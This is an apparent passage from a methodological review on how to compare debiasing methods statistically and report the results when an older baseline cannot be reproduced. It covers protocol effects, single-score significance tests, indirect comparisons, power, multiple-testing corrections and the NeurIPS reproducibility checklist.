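Researchers whose method ranks low in a shared benchmark can object that the benchmark favors other methods and that different design choices would have been just as reasonable. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give good evidence for this in *Different Horses for Different Courses*. They revisited a benchmark that had tested seven methods on tabular data with one fixed set of training settings and named HSIC the best. When they varied the batch size, learning rate and model architecture on the Adult data, two other methods matched or outperformed HSIC under some settings.

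The methods' results vary across datasets partly because of implementation details. HSIC estimates unfairness by comparing pairs of people within a training batch, so it benefits from large batches, and it did less well on two small datasets where the batches were smaller. LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but well on COMPAS. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the way the benchmark encoded categories had given LAFTR too many input columns on the other datasets.

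Identical settings do not guarantee equal tuning. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, found that reducing one kind of bias in a language model often made others worse. When testing a method called BiasEdit, they edited the next-to-last layer of all ten models, although its creators had investigated which layers work best. That choice may have caused some of the side effects.

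It is better to fix the data, metric and selection rule but search for each method's settings separately. *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information* (2024) does this for its baselines, trying ten combinations of settings for one and six for another. For every method, it then uses the most aggressive setting that keeps accuracy above 97% of the original. When Ganesh and colleagues allowed a free search, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on the German credit data. But their search included random seeds, so lucky runs contributed to each method's best results.

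Giving every method the same number of tries can still favour methods with fewer settings. If each setting has ten possible values, 100 tries are enough to test every value for a method with one setting, but only a tenth of the 1,000 combinations for a method with three. The metric can favour some methods too. In the BBQ half of *BiasFreeBench*, the right answer is always "unknown", so a prompt that makes a model refuse every question would get a perfect score.

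A protocol chosen separately for each paper is no less arbitrary than a shared one, and the people who choose it want their own method to win. A shared protocol at least applies the same choices to every method, and other researchers can change those choices to see whether the ranking holds. If a method's rank changes with the batch size, as HSIC's did, the useful finding is which method suits which conditions.

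### What a shared benchmark says about the original claims

Results on a shared benchmark can undermine a general claim, such as that a method reduces bias more than earlier ones, but they can't refute the narrower claim that it did so on a particular model and dataset. To test that, a team also has to run the methods under the original protocol. If the method beats the earlier ones there but not on the shared benchmark, the original result was real but does not generalize. If it beats them on neither, the original result has failed to reproduce, unless the team made a mistake in running the method.

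The benchmark may also test a modified version of the method. FIS, for example, was designed to choose useful examples from a pool of partly unlabelled data. Tan and colleagues adapted it to fully labelled data by splitting the training set in two, and the adapted version did not improve accuracy for both groups on any of the seven test sets. This is a reason not to use FIS in this way, but it is little evidence of how well FIS works in the setting it was designed for.

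Methods without working code often don't get tested. Cruz and Hardt note that ready-to-use implementations exist for far fewer fairness methods than researchers have proposed. Shared benchmarks therefore probably underrepresent the published results that are hardest to reproduce.

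## Significance tests against a baseline that was not reproduced

Authors who cannot run an older method often copy its published score, and some then test whether their own method's lead is statistically significant.

Copying comparison scores from other papers is common well beyond debiasing. Of the 40 technical reports on open-weight language models covered by *The novelty exposed* (2026), 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and eight reran the competing models under one setup. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) found in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* that nearly 40% of machine translation papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with copied scores, which had been rare before 2015. They also found that significance tests became much less common in machine translation papers after 2016. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review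 of a technique that generates extra training examples for rare classes, describes baseline results that were reused without disclosing that they were copied.

Suppose a team trains a new debiasing method five times and gets stereotype scores with a mean of 54.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, where the ideal is 50. The best older method has no working code, so the team copies its only published score, 57.0, which comes from a single run. The new method seems to be three points better. (All of these numbers are invented.)

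If some runs fell below 50, the team would have to calculate each run's distance from 50 before averaging, because runs of 46 and 54 average to a perfect 50 even though each is four points off.

### What the three points consist of

Let $\mu_N$ and $\mu_B$ be the expected scores of the new method and the older baseline under the new team's protocol, and $\mu_B^{\text{old}}$ the baseline's expected score under its original protocol. The observed difference between the copied score $B$ and the new method's average $\bar{N}$ is then

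$$B - \bar{N} = \underbrace{(\mu_B - \mu_N)}_{\text{methods}} + \underbrace{(\mu_B^{\text{old}} - \mu_B)}_{\text{protocol}} + \underbrace{(\varepsilon_B - \bar{\varepsilon}_N)}_{\text{chance}}.$$

The three points could come entirely from the methods, or half a point could come from the methods and 2.5 from the protocol.

Changing only the scoring can produce a protocol effect of that size. Marie and colleagues calculated BLEU, the standard automatic measure of translation quality, for one fixed set of Chinese-to-English translations. The score was 36.6 with the usual processing and 39.5 after they changed how the text was split into words and normalized its punctuation.

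If the two methods vary between runs with standard deviations $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_N$, the chance term has a variance of

$$\sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_N^2}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs of the new method. More runs shrink only the second part. With both standard deviations at 2.0, the chance term has a standard deviation of 2.83 points for one run, 2.19 for five and 2.00 for an unlimited number. After five runs, the new team has almost nothing left to gain from running its own method again.

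More runs do not change the protocol effect. Wang and colleagues use a similar model for reproduction attempts, treating a score as the true value plus a systematic shift plus chance, and point out that repetition does not change the shift.

The standard deviation of 2.0 may also understate the variation due to chance. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) distinguish between the uncertainty due to fitting a model, choosing the model and sampling the data, and write that fairness research rarely quantifies it. Five training seeds with one tuned setting and one data split leave out most of the uncertainty due to model choice and data sampling.

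### Testing five runs against one number

The obvious test is a one-sample t-test, which asks whether the new method's true mean could be 57.0. It divides the difference by the standard error of the new method's mean:

$$t = \frac{57.0 - 54.0}{2.0/\sqrt{5}} = 3.35$$

Five runs give four degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.03. If the true mean were 57.0, a difference of at least three points in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. Many papers would report that difference as significant.

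The mistake is to treat 57.0 as the older method's true mean, when it is the result of one run. Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. As the CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* explains, the one-sample test treats the patient's score as a constant with zero variance. Crawford and Howell's test instead gives it the same variance as the controls' scores. In the debiasing example, the copied score is the patient and the five runs are the controls:

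$$t = \frac{57.0 - 54.0}{2.0\,\sqrt{1 + 1/5}} = 1.37$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.24. *Single case research in neuropsychology* (Crawford and Garthwaite, 2012) compared five methods used for this problem. Three were the same test under different names and had grossly inflated false positive rates. Crawford and Howell's test was one of the two that controlled the rate.

The size of the inflation can be worked out. Suppose the two methods are equally good, the protocols match, and all scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Crawford and Howell's statistic then follows a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The one-sample statistic has the same numerator but a smaller denominator, so it is always larger by a factor of

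$$\frac{\sqrt{1+1/5}}{\sqrt{1/5}} = \sqrt{6} \approx 2.45.$$

The one-sample test is significant when its statistic is beyond ±2.776, which happens whenever the correct statistic is beyond ±1.13 (2.776/2.45). If two methods are equally good, the correct statistic follows a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and is that far from zero 32% of the time. The test therefore gives a significant result in about one such comparison out of three, when it should do so in one out of 20.

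For $n$ runs the factor is $\sqrt{n+1}$, so the problem gets worse as the new team does more work:

| Runs of the new method | False positive rate of the one-sample test |
|---|---|
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 65% |

Extra runs make the team more certain of its own mean, and the test wrongly extends that certainty to the copied score.

Crawford and Howell's test assumes that the baseline has the same standard deviation as the new method, which nobody can check from a single baseline score. Standard deviations can differ a lot even between versions of one method. When FairCLIP was rerun with the official code, the standard deviation of its AUC ranged from 1.60 to 4.15 across versions, though each estimate came from only three runs. The test also assumes that 57.0 is a typical run. If 57.0 was the baseline's best run, a typical score would be higher, and the comparison is unfair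 to the new method.

The p-value also depends on whether 57.0 comes from one run, which papers often don't specify. If it were the mean of five runs with the same spread, the p-value would be about 0.08. The 0.03 from the one-sample test would be right only if the older paper had averaged an unlimited number of runs.

### Welch's test

If the older paper reports a mean, a standard deviation and a number of runs, the new team can use Welch's t-test, which doesn't need the individual scores and allows the two methods to have different spreads. With means $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$, standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, and run counts $n_A$ and $n_B$, the statistic is

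$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}},$$

and its degrees of freedom are approximately

$$\nu = \frac{(s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1} + \dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}.$$

Suppose the older paper had reported a mean of 57.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0 over five runs. Then $t$ is 2.37 with eight degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.045. With three runs instead of five, the p-value would be about 0.10.

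Papers often leave out the statistics needed for a significance test. *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, could not test its results against the originals because the original papers gave only mean scores. It reported the absolute differences instead.

*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) uses Welch's test to compare models, with five scores per model from five-fold cross-validation. The test assumes that the scores are independent, but they are not, because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share 75% of their data. The tests are also one-sided at the 5% level, with rules for rejecting in both directions. If the direction is chosen after seeing the scores, the chance of a false positive is 10%.

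The most important condition for using a copied baseline is that both protocols match. Welch's test compares $\mu_N$ with $\mu_B^{\text{old}}$, so its p-value reflects differences in both method and protocol. Suppose the methods are equally good, but the original protocol makes the older one score 2.5 points higher. With five runs each and standard deviations of 2.0, the test would find a significant advantage for the new method about 41% of the time. With 20 runs each, it would do so about 97% of the time. In these cases, the test would be detecting a real difference between the protocols.

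### Comparing each method with its own untreated model

Most debiasing papers also report the untreated model's score, which gives some information about the protocol effect. Suppose the untreated model scores 61.0 in the older paper and 58.5 in the new setup:

| | Older paper | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| Older method | 57.0 | could not be run |
| New method | did not exist | 54.0 |
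| Improvement on the untreated model | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The older method improved the score by 4.0 points and the new one by 4.5, so the new method's lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.5. The untreated model scores 2.5 points lower in the new setup. If the older method's score fell by the same amount, it would be 54.5, half a point above the new method's.

Medical researchers call this an anchored indirect comparison. *Treatment Comparison in Rheumatoid Arthritis* explains that when one trial compares drug A with a placebo and another compares drug B with a placebo, comparing patients' results on A directly with those on B is incorrect, because the placebo effect and the patients may differ between trials. Researchers can compare only each drug's advantage over the placebo. The standard version assumes that each drug's advantage would be the same in both trials' populations, according to *Assessing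 the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons*. For debiasing, the corresponding assumption is that the change of protocol shifts the scores of the untreated model and the older method by the same number of points.

The assumption sometimes holds surprisingly well. Between the original FACTER study and its reproduction, the untreated model's NDCG on MovieLens fell by 0.423 and FACTER's by 0.416. But it can fail in several ways:

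- **The protocol changes the scale.** If the new protocol shrinks every distance from 50 in proportion, the untreated model's distance goes from 11.0 to 8.5 and the older method's from 7.0 to 5.4. The new method's lead is then 1.4 points, not 0.5.
- **The protocol affects the method itself.** Questions that already mention gender, for example, may leave a debiasing prompt with less to correct.
- **The untreated score is wrong.** If a mistake in the older paper raised only the untreated model's score, from 59.0 to 61.0, the older method's real improvement was 2.0 points and the new method's lead is 2.5.

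Inaccurate baseline scores are a known problem outside debiasing research too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a team that re-examined seven papers on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. The team could not reproduce the improvements because the papers had reported scores for the original models that were far too low. Subtracting a baseline score that is too low makes a method look better than it is, so comparing two methods by their improvement over the untreated model is only reliable if both untreated scores are accurate.

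Rerunning another method from the older paper, if one still runs, would partly check the assumption. A common shift becomes more plausible if that method's score also falls by about 2.5 points in the new setup, but subtraction is unsafe if the score rises.

Subtracting the untreated model's score can also add uncertainty. If the untreated model is a published one that nobody retrains, its score doesn't vary between seeds. Crawford and Howell's test then gives a p-value of about 0.83 for the remaining half-point difference, with a 95% interval from 5.6 points worse to 6.6 points better. If each team instead trained its own untreated model once, and scores for that model have a standard deviation of 2.0 points between seeds, the standard deviation of the difference due to chance rises from 2.19 to 3.58 points.

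The loss of precision is well known in medicine. *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons* reports that, under simple assumptions, an indirect comparison needs four times as many trials as a direct one to be equally precise. Splitting the trials evenly between the two drugs doubles the variance of each estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again.

### Whether a rerun agrees with the published score

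Suppose the original code for the older method later becomes available, and five reruns in the new setup give a mean of 54.5 and a standard deviation of 2.0. The new team might want to know whether the published 57.0 is compatible with these runs.

A confidence interval for the mean is the wrong tool. It extends from 52.02 to 56.98, which just excludes 57.0, but it describes where the long-run average probably lies. A single published run will often fall outside it. The right tool is a prediction interval, which describes where one more run would probably fall:

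$$\bar{x} \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}} = 54.5 \pm 2.776 \times 2.0 \times \sqrt{1.2} = 54.5 \pm 6.1$$

The 95% prediction interval from the reruns is 48.4 to 60.6, so the published score is compatible with them. Checking whether a score falls outside this interval is equivalent to running Crawford and Howell's test at the 0.05 level.

Wang and colleagues used this interval on 1,463 published scores from 36 recent machine-learning papers. Five people independently tried to reproduce each score, and the published score counted as compatible if it lay within the interval, which extended at least 1% of the mean on either side. If the published score was an average over several seeds, each person also had to produce such an average. Of the 1,463 scores, 1,029 (70.3%) were compatible and 183 (12.5%) were not. They could not reproduce the rest because of missing files, faulty code,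 limited access or a lack of computing power.

Compatibility is weak evidence when runs vary a lot. In 328 of the 1,029 compatible cases, the five results spanned more than 10% of the published score. In the debiasing example, a protocol effect of 2.5 points would usually go unnoticed, because the interval reaches 6.1 points in each direction. A score outside the interval is more informative because it suggests a systematic difference or an unusually lucky published run, although one in 20 faithful scores would also fall outside by chance.

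### Paired tests

Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones difficult, and a paired test uses this to detect smaller differences. McNemar's test, for example, looks only at the items on which two models made different choices. On a test with 200 sentence pairs, a stereotype score of 57.0 means 114 stereotyped choices and a score of 54.0 means 108. Many patterns of disagreement lead to those totals:

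| Only the older model chose the stereotype | Only the new model chose the stereotype | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 items | 0 items | 0.03 |
| 36 items | 30 items | 0.54 |

The scores are 57.0 and 54.0 in both rows, but the difference is significant only in the upper row. A team that copies the 57.0 can't tell which row applies without the older model's answer to every item, and papers rarely publish those answers.

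Even with the baseline's answers to each test item, McNemar's test compares two trained models, not the methods that produced them. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) trained the same neural network 100,000 times with different seeds on each of seven language tasks, then compared pairs of the models with a significance test that resampled the test items. Because both models in each pair came from the same method, at most 5% of the pairs should have differed significantly, but between 10.7% and 34.5% did, depending on the task. Choosing the best of 50 models on validation data before each comparison lowered the rates only slightly, to between 9.4% and 29.1%.

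The models in those pairs probably did differ in quality, so the test was not faulty, but the difference came from the seed, not the method.

Tests that treat each run as one data point have a different limit. If all runs use the same test set, the result applies only to that test set, as Knopov and Shvai (2026) explain in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. A method may happen to suit those particular items, and neither adding runs nor measuring the spread between them would reveal this.

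Researchers can also pair runs by seed. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trains both methods with the same seeds and tests the differences, whose variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Pairing helps if a seed that is good for one method tends to be good for the other. It may not help if the methods use random numbers differently, because the same seed then leads to unrelated choices.

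Du's permutation test assumes that, if the methods are equally good, the difference for each seed is as likely to be positive as negative. Three seeds allow only eight combinations of signs, and in two of them all the signs match, so the p-value can't fall below 2/8, or 0.25. Du tried six real changes to image and text classifiers with three seeds each, and none was significant. He considers this caution a safeguard and expects the test to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds. But with five seeds the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so the test needs at least six to reach 0.05.

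An unpaired Welch test gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 for Du's two changes to the text classifier. He treats these as signs that the test finds significance too readily. But both changes were meant to improve the classifier, so the test may have detected real improvements.

None of this is possible with a copied baseline, which has no runs for the new team to pair with its own.

### What three runs can detect

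The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Suppose the new method really is three points better, both methods have a standard deviation of 2.0, and the protocols match:

| Runs of the new method | Runs of the older method | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (copied) | 18% |
| Unlimited | 1 (copied) | 32% |
| 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 8 | 80% |

Running each method three times is nearly as informative as running one method an unlimited number of times and comparing it with a single copied score. If each method had only one run, the earlier rule of 2.77 standard deviations would require a difference of 5.5 points.

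Detecting smaller differences takes far more runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated several tests in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They found that reaching 80% power takes close to 20 runs per method when the difference is one standard deviation, and more than 50 when it is half a standard deviation. In the debiasing example, those differences are two points and one point.

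Low power also makes the significant results misleading. With three runs per method and observed standard deviations of 2.0, two methods' observed means have to differ by more than 4.5 points to be significantly different. Papers that detect a true difference of three points will therefore usually report a much larger one.

Switching to a test with fewer assumptions does not solve the problem. Colas and colleagues found very high false positive rates for bootstrap tests on small samples. They advise against using bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs, or permutation tests with fewer than 10. Their earlier paper, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), had set the minimum for the bootstrap at 20.

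Authors with very few runs may do better to report every result. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of language models trained on their own answers, used three seeds and reported the spread instead of a combined p-value. One method changed accuracy by +0.040, −0.028 and −0.010 across the three seeds, so a paper using only the first seed would have reported an improvement.

A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equally good. To show that, researchers have to choose a margin too small to matter and demonstrate that the difference lies within it. Knopov and Shvai describe an earlier study by Knopov that compared two training methods with two runs each. The methods' AUCs were within 0.006 of each other, but the study could not establish that the true difference was below 0.01. A later simulation showed that, with two runs each, even identical methods would have passed this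 test only about 3% of the time. They would have needed 12 runs each for an 80% chance of passing.

Their formula for the number of runs per method, for two equally good methods and an 80% chance of success, is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the margin. With a standard deviation of 2.0, showing that two debiasing methods are within one point of each other takes about 70 runs of each. The half-point lead that remained after subtracting the untreated models is therefore no evidence that the methods are equivalent.

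### Several baselines and several metrics

Debiasing papers usually make more than one comparison. A table with eight baselines and three metrics allows 24 tests of the new method. If the method were no better than any baseline and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71%.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive across a set of tests at 5% or less. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Suppose tests against four baselines give p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.045. All four are below 0.05, but only the first difference is significant after the correction, because 0.004 is below its threshold of 0.0125 and 0.020 is above its threshold of 0.0167.

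Whether a result stays significant after correction for multiple tests depends on which tests are corrected together. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, applies Holm's correction within seven groups of 10 to 150 tests and also reports a correction over all 290. Ginjala and colleagues used a less strict correction, Benjamini–Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. They applied it to seven group attributes at a time, and the effect of audio compression remained significant for only two, age and gender.

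*Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024) warns that an unqualified push for more correction for multiple testing may have negative consequences. Whether a correction is needed depends on the claim. Authors need one if they highlight whichever of 24 comparisons came out significant. They don't need one to claim that their method beats all eight baselines on a given metric, provided that all eight tests are significant, because a false claim would require every test to come out in the method's favour.

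Researchers who compare methods over many datasets can treat each dataset as one observation. *Weighted Sampling for Combined Model Selection and Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) summarizes the usual advice, which goes back to a 2006 paper by Demšar. Researchers first test whether any of the methods differ, then compare them in pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons.

None of these corrections accounts for a protocol effect that several rows share. If a team copies eight baseline scores from one paper whose protocol raises every stereotype score by 2.5 points, its own method gets a 2.5-point advantage over all eight. Eight significant wins may then all come from the protocol difference, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem. Adding more datasets doesn't help if the same difference affects each of them.

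### How large a protocol effect would erase the gain

Since the protocol effect is unknown, the team can work out how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Take the version of the example in which the older paper reports five runs, with a mean of 57.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0. If the older method would score lower in the new setup, its lower score reduces the new method's lead:

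| Assumed fall in the older method's score | New method's lead | p-value (Welch) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.045 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 (as for the untreated model) | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4.0 | −1.0 | 0.45 |

A fall of 3.0 points erases the gain. With these spreads and run counts, the lead must be at least 2.92 points for a p-value below 0.05, so a protocol effect of 0.09 points is enough to make the difference non-significant. The untreated model's score changed by 2.5 points, almost 30 times as much.

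If the team can estimate how much scores usually shift between the two setups, it can include that estimate in the test. Suppose the shifts average zero and have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The variance of the observed difference then grows by $2.5^2$, and more runs do not reduce that part. Even with unlimited runs of both methods, a lead would have to exceed $1.96 \times 2.5 = 4.9$ points to be significant. The team would have to estimate the 2.5 from methods that it can run in its own setup and compare with their published scores, and with only two or three such methods the estimate would be rough.

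## How to report a comparison with an unreproducible baseline

A team that cannot reproduce an older debiasing method can leave the method out of the comparison, copy the published score, report the score from the team's own version, or report both scores.

If the team leaves the method out, every number in the results table comes from one protocol. But the missing method may be the strongest competitor, and readers can't tell whether the team really couldn't run it or left it out because that was convenient. The team should at least name the method in the text and explain why they left it out.

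Copying protects the older method from a weak rebuild, but the unknown protocol effect may be larger than the new method's lead.

A team that writes its own version of a baseline controls the protocol, but a poor version makes the team's new method look better. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example, although it addresses misleading shortcuts in training data rather than social bias. The main competing method, Razor, needs a fixed list of possible answers, so the team applied it to three classification datasets and left the question-answering data unchanged. On the three question-answering tests with Llama 3.1, Razor therefore scored within 0.1 points of ordinary fine-tuning. An appendix explains the change, but the results table labels the row only "Razor".

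Reporting both the baseline's published score and the score from a rerun lets readers see how far apart they are. It takes more space, and authors can still base the abstract on whichever score suits them. When both scores exist, this is usually the best option, as long as the authors decide before seeing the results which score they will base the main claim on.

### How the FACTER reproducers handled UP5

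UP5 was the main fairness baseline in the original FACTER paper. It trains a small set of extra vectors, called a prefix, that steer an existing recommendation model. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues could not find the recommendation model's trained weights in UP5's public repository, and training it themselves would have exceeded their computing budget. Even the weights would not have been enough, because the repository also lacked the code that inserts the prefix. A request to UP5's authors for the code and a public request on the repository both went unanswered.

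The reproducers printed UP5's published scores in a column for the original study, left its place in the column of reproduced scores empty, and gave the reason in a footnote. They drew direct comparisons only between the methods they had run. These MovieLens results show why that was sensible:

| Measure | UP5, published | FACTER, published | FACTER, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@10 (higher is better) | 0.427 | 0.445 | 0.029 |
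| Difference between groups, SNSR (lower is better) | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.032 |
| Change when a user's demographics change, CFR (lower is better) | 0.613 | 0.591 | 0.702 |
| Violations (lower is better) | 28 | 5 | 9.0 or 35.3 |

Comparing the first column with the last would have made UP5's recommendations seem almost 15 times better than FACTER's. FACTER would have scored better on one fairness measure and worse on another. It would have had fewer violations than UP5 with the moving threshold (9.0) but more with the fixed one (35.3).

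The original paper reported that FACTER beat UP5 on all of these measures and on recall for both datasets. The reproduction neither confirms nor refutes that claim. But the team added a baseline it could run, the fixed fairness instruction described earlier, and readers could learn more about FACTER's repair loop from it than from UP5.

Authors who propose a new method gain when a competing method drops out of the comparison, so they should give readers a fuller account of their attempts to reproduce it. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues had nothing to gain from UP5's absence because they were not proposing a rival method.

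### Comparing with the better of the two scores

When a team has both a published score for an older method and a score from its own rerun, it could always compare its new method with the better of the two. That way, a weak rerun wouldn't inflate the new method's lead. In the MABEL paper, for example, this would cut the new method's lead over Context-Debias from 7.1 points to 0.9.

But the rule also favors inflated scores. If the original authors chose their best model on the test data, every later method has to beat that result, even if nobody can obtain it honestly. A mismatch between protocols can have the same effect. A new method tested under the FACTER reproducers' protocol would almost certainly score below FACTER's published NDCG, however good the method was.

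If both scores come from single runs with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, chance also makes the better one 1.1 points better than the method's true mean on average.

The rule isn't always cautious either. In the previous section's invented example, the new method had a stereotype score of 54.0 and the older one a published score of 57.0, but the older method would probably have scored about 54.5 in the new setup. Suppose the team rebuilds the older method badly and gets 56.5. That is the better of the two available scores, so the new method appears to lead by 2.5 points, when its lead over a well-run baseline would be about 0.5.

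If the untreated model has nearly the same score in both papers, the protocols probably match, and authors should claim to beat the older method only if they beat its score in each paper. If the untreated scores differ, comparing each method's improvement over its own untreated model is more informative.

### From the released code to a claim

A team can work through these steps in order and stop as soon as it has a version that matches the published score:

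1. **Run the released code.** Use the original data and the published settings, and record the code's version and every change needed to make it run.
2. **Match the untreated model's published score.** If nobody has to train the untreated model, a mismatch points to the data, prompt, metric or model version. Until the team resolves it, the debiased score is hard to interpret.
3. **Write to the original authors.** Ask specific questions, such as which split they used and how many runs the score averages, and request the weights and the model's answer to every test item. Report whether they replied.
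4. **Reimplement the method within a stated budget.** Set the limit in advance, in working hours and computing time, and give the baseline as many tries at finding good settings as the new method gets.
5. **Log every guess.** Write down what the paper specifies, what the code does, which option the team chose and why.
6. **Choose the claim.** It should go no further than the evidence from the earlier steps.

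Miró López-Feliu and colleagues published a log of this kind for FACTER, with seven entries. Two entries record decisions that used the published results in different ways. The team ruled out a single relevant film per user because the published scores would then be impossible, which is a legitimate use of a published number. It adopted the moving threshold partly because the results came closest to the original study's.

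Choosing a version of a method because its score matches the published one is risky. Suppose a paper leaves five details open and each has two plausible readings, which gives 32 possible versions. If their scores scatter independently around 59 with a standard deviation of 2, the version closest to a published 57.0 will typically be within about 0.1 points of it, even if all 32 are wrong. A team that picks this version can't then cite the match as evidence that it rebuilt the method correctly.

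In Wang and colleagues' study, the people who reran the experiments had to choose any unspecified seeds and numbers of repetitions before looking at scores. They were not allowed to adjust the procedure or repeat valid runs to bring the result closer to the published value. When a method's description can be read in two ways and the choice affects the score, a team can run both versions and report both scores.

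### When to drop "significantly better"

How far a claim of significance can go depends on what the team managed to run:

| Evidence | What the new method can be "significantly better" than |
|---|---|
| A rerun or rebuilt version that matches the published score, with several runs of each method | The older method, under this protocol |
| A version that does not match the published score | The team's own version of the older method |
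| A copied mean with its standard deviation and number of runs, and matching untreated scores | The published result, if the authors state that they assume equal protocols |
| A copied score without those details, or with a different untreated score | Nothing, so the authors should drop the phrase |

Here, a match means the published score lies within the prediction interval from the team's own runs. Authors should report the width of that interval.

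Even with a matching rerun of method A, authors should not write "significantly outperforms method A" if they ran each method only once or if their test resampled only the test items. When A's score is copied from a publication, removing "significantly" is not enough, but "scores better than the published result for A" is accurate.

The following sample sentences use invented stereotype scores, with an ideal of 50. For a matched rerun:

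> We ran method A with its authors' code and settings. Five runs scored 57.2 ± 0.5, and the published score is 57.0. Our method scored 54.0 ± 0.5, which is significantly closer to 50 (difference 3.2 points, 95% interval 2.5 to 3.9).

For a partial match:

> Method B has no public code, so we rebuilt it from the paper within 40 hours. Our version improved on the untreated model but scored 59.0 ± 0.5, while the published score is 56.5. We could not explain the gap. Our method scored significantly better than our version of Method B and 2.5 points better than the published result. We do not know how our method compares with the original implementation.

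For a copied score:

> We could not run method C because its weights are not public and its authors did not reply. Its score of 53.1 comes from the original paper, where the untreated model scored 58.5, compared with 61.0 in our evaluation. We list method C's score for reference and draw no conclusion about which method is better.

### Copied scores and bold type in a table

Many readers look only at the results table, so the table should show where each score came from:

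| Method | Stereotype score | Runs | Where the score came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 61.0 | 1 | Run here, no training |
| Method A | 57.2 ± 0.5 | 5 | Authors' code |
| Method B (our version) | 59.0 ± 0.5 | 5 | Rebuilt; published score 56.5 |
| New method | **54.0 ± 0.5** | 5 | Run here |
| Method C † | 53.1 | 1 | Copied; untreated model scored 58.5 there |

Bold type usually marks the best score in a column, which makes sense only if the scores being compared come from the same protocol. Method C therefore has a separate row at the bottom, marked with a dagger, and its scores can't be bold. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues likewise chose the bold scores separately among the original results and among their own.

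This convention can also favour the new method. Method C's score is closer to 50 than the new method's, but a reader who looks for bold type will miss it. Authors should therefore mention in the text any copied score that is better than their own. Here they could add that C improved on its untreated model by 5.4 points and the new method by 7.0, and warn that the two protocols differ.

### What NeurIPS asks and excuses

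The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires a checklist with every submission. Authors must say whether they provide the code, data and instructions for reproducing their main results, which "include your new method and baselines". If only some experiments are reproducible, they should state which. In the version Sun and colleagues attached to their paper, authors should also explain why any experiments are left out of the scripts.

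Other questions cover data splits, how the authors chose the settings, and error bars, including which source of variation the bars represent. Authors should also state the version of any existing code, data or model they use. No question covers whether they ran each baseline or copied its score, so a paper can meet the checklist's requirements without marking any copied scores.

The conference accepts "no" if the authors justify it. They can withhold code because it is proprietary, or omit error bars because computing them costs too much. A paper can't be rejected simply for lacking code, unless the code is central to its contribution.

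The NeurIPS (2026) handbook also relaxes the duty to compare with very recent work. Reviewers generally should not reject a submission over its comparison with papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026, although authors should still run such comparisons where feasible. The handbook has no similar exemption for an older method whose code does not work.

The handbook tells reviewers to reward rather than punish authors for being open about limitations, so in principle authors risk little by admitting that they could not run a baseline. They may still fear that a reviewer will treat the admission as a weakness, a fear the checklist guidelines acknowledge.

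A failed attempt to reproduce a baseline can also be published as a separate paper. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* introduced an official track for reproducibility studies in 2026. The track is open to confirmations, partial replications and failures, but the journal TMLR must accept a study before it can be submitted there.

### What AI agents change

Researchers often copy scores because rerunning old code takes days. AI agents can now install software, run experiments and fix errors by themselves, which makes rerunning the code much less work.

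Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1 in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. In each task, the agent gets a paper's code and data and has to run the code and answer questions about the results. The best agent solved all 39, and the next four solved 38 each. These tasks are easier than reproducing many real baselines because the benchmark includes only code that someone had already confirmed would run.

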